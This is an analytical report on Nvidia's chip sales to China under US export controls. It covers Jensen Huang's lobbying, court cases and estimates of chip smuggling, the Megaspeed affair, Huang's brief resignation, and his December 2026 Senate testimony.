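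Until recently Chinese companies could make up part of the shortage by renting Nvidia chips abroad. Wang estimates that overseas data centres provide about 30 per cent of their AI computing power. Beijing's import limits therefore affected them less, since a company that could not import an H200 could often rent one in Malaysia. The American rule of 16 November 2026 requires a licence for foreign data centres to provide Chinese customers with significant computing power. Tencent has since warned that a future version of its Hunyuan model could take longer to develop, and Alibaba has warned that it may scale back its long-term data centre plans. If the rule stays in force, Beijing will have to choose between admitting more Nvidia chips and accepting slower progress at its AI companies.

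The companies still seem to be looking for ways to buy from Nvidia. In October Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weaker than the H200 and comply with the export rules. At list price the cards would cost more than $35 billion, compared with the $19.7 billion that all Chinese customers spent with Nvidia in the year to January 2026. The orders may not be filled, as happened with orders for the RTX Pro 6000D.

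### How far to trust the unnamed sources

The FT corrected its RTX Pro 6000D story on the day it appeared. An early version said the regulator had told companies to stop buying "all" Nvidia AI chips, and the newspaper then removed the word "all". Although the early version cited three people familiar with the matter, it overstated an order about one product as a ban on the whole range. Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025) repeated the FT's claim, so it was not independent evidence, and it also had to be corrected.

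Unnamed sources are most reliable on facts they could observe directly, such as the terms of a deal they helped to negotiate or the absence of a licence they were waiting for. The reports on the 15 per cent share and the stalled H200 covered such facts, and public statements soon supported the central facts in both. Sources are less reliable on the scope of an order they heard about second-hand, or the size of a stockpile that no single person may have counted.

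Unnamed officials and documents are least reliable on what a government will do next. In August 2025, a source in Washington could know that Nvidia had agreed to pay the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from certain chip sales in China without knowing that Beijing would leave it with almost no such sales.

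## Profiles and public records: Jensen Huang's lobbying and chip smuggling

### The "global salesman"

In the autumn of 2025, Acton and two FT colleagues profiled Huang as a salesman to governments. *How Nvidia's Jensen Huang became AI's global salesman* (Acton, Bradshaw and Cornish, 2025) begins with a party Huang gave in central London on 18 September, the day after he attended a state banquet for Trump at Windsor Castle. Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, and Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, joined him on stage at the event, which one guest called "totally unhinged". Huang pledged £2 billion for British AI start-ups and told eight companies, one after another, that he would invest in their next funding round.

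Huang tells governments that they need "sovereign" AI, meaning their own national system, from the data centres to the rules on data. Nvidia sells the chips for it and often invests in the local company that buys them. In Britain that company is Nscale, a "neocloud" (a company that rents out AI computing power) founded in 2024. Nvidia planned to invest £500 million in Nscale and sell it hundreds of thousands of chips. Acton and colleagues put Nscale's value at $3 billion and attribute it largely to Nvidia's support. They describe Huang striking similar partnerships elsewhere in Europe and in the Middle East, Japan and Malaysia.

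The arrangement is partly circular, since some of Nvidia's investment can come back to it as revenue. But £500 million, about $670 million at the time, covers only a small part of an order for 200,000 chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, they would cost $6 billion, twice what Nscale was worth. Nscale therefore needed other investors and lenders. According to Patience, by November 2026 the neoclouds that Nvidia had helped to finance were finding it harder to raise money.

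In October 2026 Nvidia made another, similar investment in Britain, promising $250 million of computing power over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents, at institutions including Oxford, University College London and Imperial College. The researchers will use the computers of Nvidia's British cloud partners. 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA's $250 Million UK Compute Pledge Is Also a Market-Building Move* (2026) points out that this creates demand for Nvidia's hardware.

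Calling a system "sovereign" overstates its independence when it depends on one American supplier for both chips and cash. The sales campaign gave Huang a second reason, besides China, to oppose export controls, because the worldwide licensing scheme of January 2025 would have capped sales to many of the countries he was courting, including Malaysia.

### Lobbying in Washington

Lutnick appeared at Huang's party and, according to the FT, brokered Huang's early access to Trump. He also oversees Nvidia's export licences, because his department includes the Bureau of Industry and Security.

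The clearest contest in Congress was over the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before exporting them to China and other restricted countries. The Senate included the act in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025. Nvidia opposed it, and Huang lobbied against it in Washington in early December. Days later, the final defence bill omitted the act, and Trump approved H200 sales to China the same week.

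Huang may not deserve credit for both results. The White House also opposed the GAIN AI Act, and bills that the president's advisers dislike often fail even without corporate opposition. Microsoft and Amazon, two of Nvidia's biggest customers, lobbied for the bill, which would have given them priority in buying chips.

Nvidia defeated the bill, but the policy behind it survived as a licensing rule, which officials can change more easily than a law. The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security required H200 exporters to certify that Chinese orders would not delay American ones. A year later, Huang endorsed the principle himself in his written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), saying that America should always get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country.

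Federal lobbying disclosures give only a partial record of such campaigns. Companies must report each quarter how much they spent on lobbying, which bills and issues they worked on, and which agencies and houses of Congress their lobbyists contacted, but they do not have to name the officials or describe the conversations. An employee counts as a lobbyist only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of their working time, so the filings may not mention a chief executive's conversations with the president.

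At the Senate hearing in December 2026, Huang confirmed that Nvidia had given $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom, a gift that does not count as a lobbying expense either. The donation came a couple of months before the administration allowed H200 sales, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, called the affair a "huge corruption scandal". Trump's investment accounts also hold millions of dollars of Nvidia stock. The White House says outside institutions manage the accounts independently and denies any conflict of interest.

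The donation was about 1 per cent of the $2.4 billion that Nvidia later earned from licensed China sales in a single quarter. At that price, Nvidia had reason to give even if it thought the gift was unlikely to matter, so the gift alone is poor evidence that it influenced Trump's approval of the H200. Trump had other motives, including trade talks with China and the government's 25 per cent share.

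Access to Trump did not always bring Huang quick results. In early April 2025 he attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, and news reports soon credited it with saving the H20 from new controls. Within days the government imposed the licence requirement anyway. The dinner alone was a poor guide to Huang's influence, although he got the reversal he wanted in July.

### The argument over the controls

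Huang's argument depends more on software than on chips. AI developers write their programs for a particular chipmaker's tools, and switching to another's takes time and money. When Chinese developers use Nvidia, their work makes its platform more useful to everyone else. If they have to use Huawei's chips instead, they improve Huawei's tools, and their employers' purchases help fund its next designs. Huawei could eventually offer a complete Chinese system to the same governments that Huang is courting, and the United States would then lose other markets as well as China. This is the reasoning behind the first principle in Huang's Senate statement, that America is best served when the world builds its AI on American technology.

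Huang also doubts that the controls hold China back much. In a July 2025 interview on Chinese state television, which Geopolitechs (2025) transcribed, he said China's AI would keep advancing without Nvidia. In November 2025 he went further and told the FT that "China is going to win the AI race" (*Nvidia CEO warns 'China is going to win the AI race'*, 2025). He blamed Western "cynicism" and pointed to China's cheaper energy and lighter regulation.

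That last remark supports his opponents' argument. If China has plenty of electricity and few regulatory obstacles, advanced chips are the main thing it lacks, and the United States has good reason to withhold them. SMIC is already running near full capacity, so each Nvidia chip that reaches China is likely to add to the country's computing power rather than replace a Chinese chip.

Supporters of the controls can also point out that Huang's plan works only if Chinese companies come to depend on Nvidia, which Beijing is determined to prevent. By rationing H200s, Beijing lets Nvidia fill the gap in China's supply while Huawei keeps its customers.

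Huang could reply that Washington caused this policy by showing, in 2022 and again in 2025, that it was willing to cut Chinese companies off. That is partly true, but China's push for self-reliance is older than the controls, and a new offer to sell would not restore the trust that the cut-offs destroyed. His argument is therefore better as a criticism of the original controls than as a reason to sell more chips now.

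The two sides also disagree, often without saying so, about how long the contest will last. Controls delay China but also push it to build its own industry. If the next two or three years of AI development matter most, that delay is very valuable even if Huawei ends up stronger. If the competition lasts for decades, Huang's worry about which system the world adopts deserves more weight.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

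Smuggling weakens the case for export controls by making them less effective. Acton appears to have written little about it. The FT's main finding came from his colleagues Zijing Wu and Eleanor Olcott, who reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the H20 controls. Their sources were sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge of the deals.

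The smuggled chips were worth a little over a fifth of Nvidia's legal H20 sales in the previous quarter, but some were far more powerful than the H20. Nvidia responded that building data centres from smuggled products made no technical or economic sense, because the company does not support or repair them. Smuggled chips are harder to maintain, but the contracts suggest that buyers wanted them anyway.

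The Justice Department's cases cover less of the trade but have firmer evidence. In December 2025 it announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, a total that includes shipments the defendants attempted but did not complete. They had used false paperwork to hide what the goods were and where they were going. On the same day as the announcement, Trump approved licensed sales to China of the H200, one of the chips in the case.

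A much larger case followed in March 2026, when prosecutors charged three people linked to Supermicro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. One was a co-founder, but the company itself was not a defendant. The indictment alleges a scheme in which a company in South-East Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers as an intermediary. Prosecutors said roughly half a billion dollars' worth reached China in a few weeks of spring 2025. Both figures are unproven allegations, so they are weaker evidence than the Texas guilty pleas.

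Adding the three sums would count some chips twice, because the periods overlap. The few weeks in the Supermicro indictment fall within the three months that Wu and Olcott studied. If both accounts are right, one scheme may have supplied around half of the FT's $1 billion, which would make the trade more concentrated than one run by many small smugglers. The scheme's size might also mean that the FT's figure was too low.

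Court cases give only a minimum for smuggling, since they include only schemes that investigators discovered, and any estimate of the total is rough. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think-tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Smuggling would seriously weaken the export controls at the top of that range but would be a minor problem at the bottom.

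H200 server prices tripled on China's unofficial market, which also suggests that the controls were limiting supply, even though they did not stop the trade. Buyers would not pay so much if smugglers could bring in as many servers as they wanted.

### Megaspeed and Huang's resignation

In May 2025 Huang said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting Nvidia's AI chips. By then one Nvidia customer, the Singapore-based cloud company Megaspeed, was already under investigation. Megaspeed bought Nvidia chips for its data centres, and US investigators suspect it of diverting some to China. It denies wrongdoing.

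The case became a crisis for Nvidia in November 2026, after the New York Times reported on Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. Jensen Huang admits the affair but says he does not believe she is an intelligence asset. Beijing calls the allegation baseless. The US attorney general, Todd Blanche, said that month that the Justice Department had reached no conclusion about her.

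Huang resigned on 12 November and left the board. The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026) reports that Kress became interim chief executive and that Harvey Jones, a former head of the chip-design software company Synopsys, became Nvidia's first board chairman. Huang offered to return the following week, and the board declined, but it reversed that decision on 23 November.

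Huamani and Madhani (2026) report in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* that the shares opened 33 per cent higher that day, at $165.57. That implies a price of about $124 before the announcement, little more than half of October's record of $239.24. The fall gave the board strong financial reasons to bring Huang back, whatever the White House wanted.

Trump nevertheless took the credit, saying, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do." Horsley, Bond and Kurtzleben (2026), in *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia*, also report him saying that the government saw no national security risk in Huang's return. Huang later told senators that Trump had phoned him twice while Huang was out of the job. Vice-President JD Vance had also offered to have officials reassure the board, according to Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*.

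This is better evidence of influence than anything in the lobbying record, though the influence is the president's over Nvidia. There was an open demand, an offer of official help and a board that reversed its decision within days. Huang now partly owes his position to a government that also licenses his exports and is investigating one of his former customers. He may find it harder to oppose that government.

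### The Senate hearing of 3 December 2026

Huang dropped his earlier denial when he testified to the Senate Banking Committee. "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said. It was the first time he had publicly acknowledged that smugglers were getting Nvidia's chips into China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He blamed a complicated supply chain in which Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, who sell servers built with them to data centres and cloud companies. The Supermicro indictment describes chips being diverted at this stage, after Nvidia has sold them.

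Huang's explanation works less well for Megaspeed, because Nvidia dealt with the company directly. NPR reports that Huang learned in 2024 of a government investigation into whether Megaspeed was diverting chips. Later, during a site visit, the company would not let Nvidia's staff inspect some servers still in their boxes. In June 2025, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, put Megaspeed on a list of companies to which Nvidia would not sell. This was at least five months after Huang learned of the investigation, and only weeks after he had said there was no evidence of diversion.

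Huang wrote in his prepared statement that, as far as he was aware, Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer that it thought was passing them on to China or planned to. This claim covers only what Nvidia believed, so it could be true even if many chips were diverted. It may not be a complete legal defence, because under US export rules a company "knows" something if it is aware of a high probability that it is true, and officials can infer this awareness from a deliberate failure to look. Senator Catherine Cortez Masto asked whether Huang had shown "willful blindness" or incompetence, and the difference could matter legally as well as politically.

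Another senator, Ruben Gallego, raised the possibility of influence. He noted that spies try to sway their targets as well as gather information, and that Huang had been seeing Alice Huang while lobbying Congress, according to a transcript in Decoding Fox News (2026), *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*. Huang denies giving her sensitive information. Nvidia's commercial interest is enough to explain his lobbying, since the company stood to earn billions from China and almost any chief executive in his position would have opposed the controls.

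Huang promised the committee several changes. Nvidia has created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice-president of global intelligence, and its chief security officer will now report to Huang. It has also introduced Fleet Intelligence, a technology to help detect smuggling. But he told senators that no company could stop smuggling alone, and asked for more cooperation between industry and government.

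Trump posted during the hearing that the investigation should be "strong, tough, and concise", and that Huang should be left to continue his work if it found nothing important. The committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December, and its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, demanded that Nvidia preserve its records, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Those records could show what Nvidia's staff knew about Megaspeed before June 2025, and how many chips Nvidia sold Megaspeed after Huang learned of the investigation.
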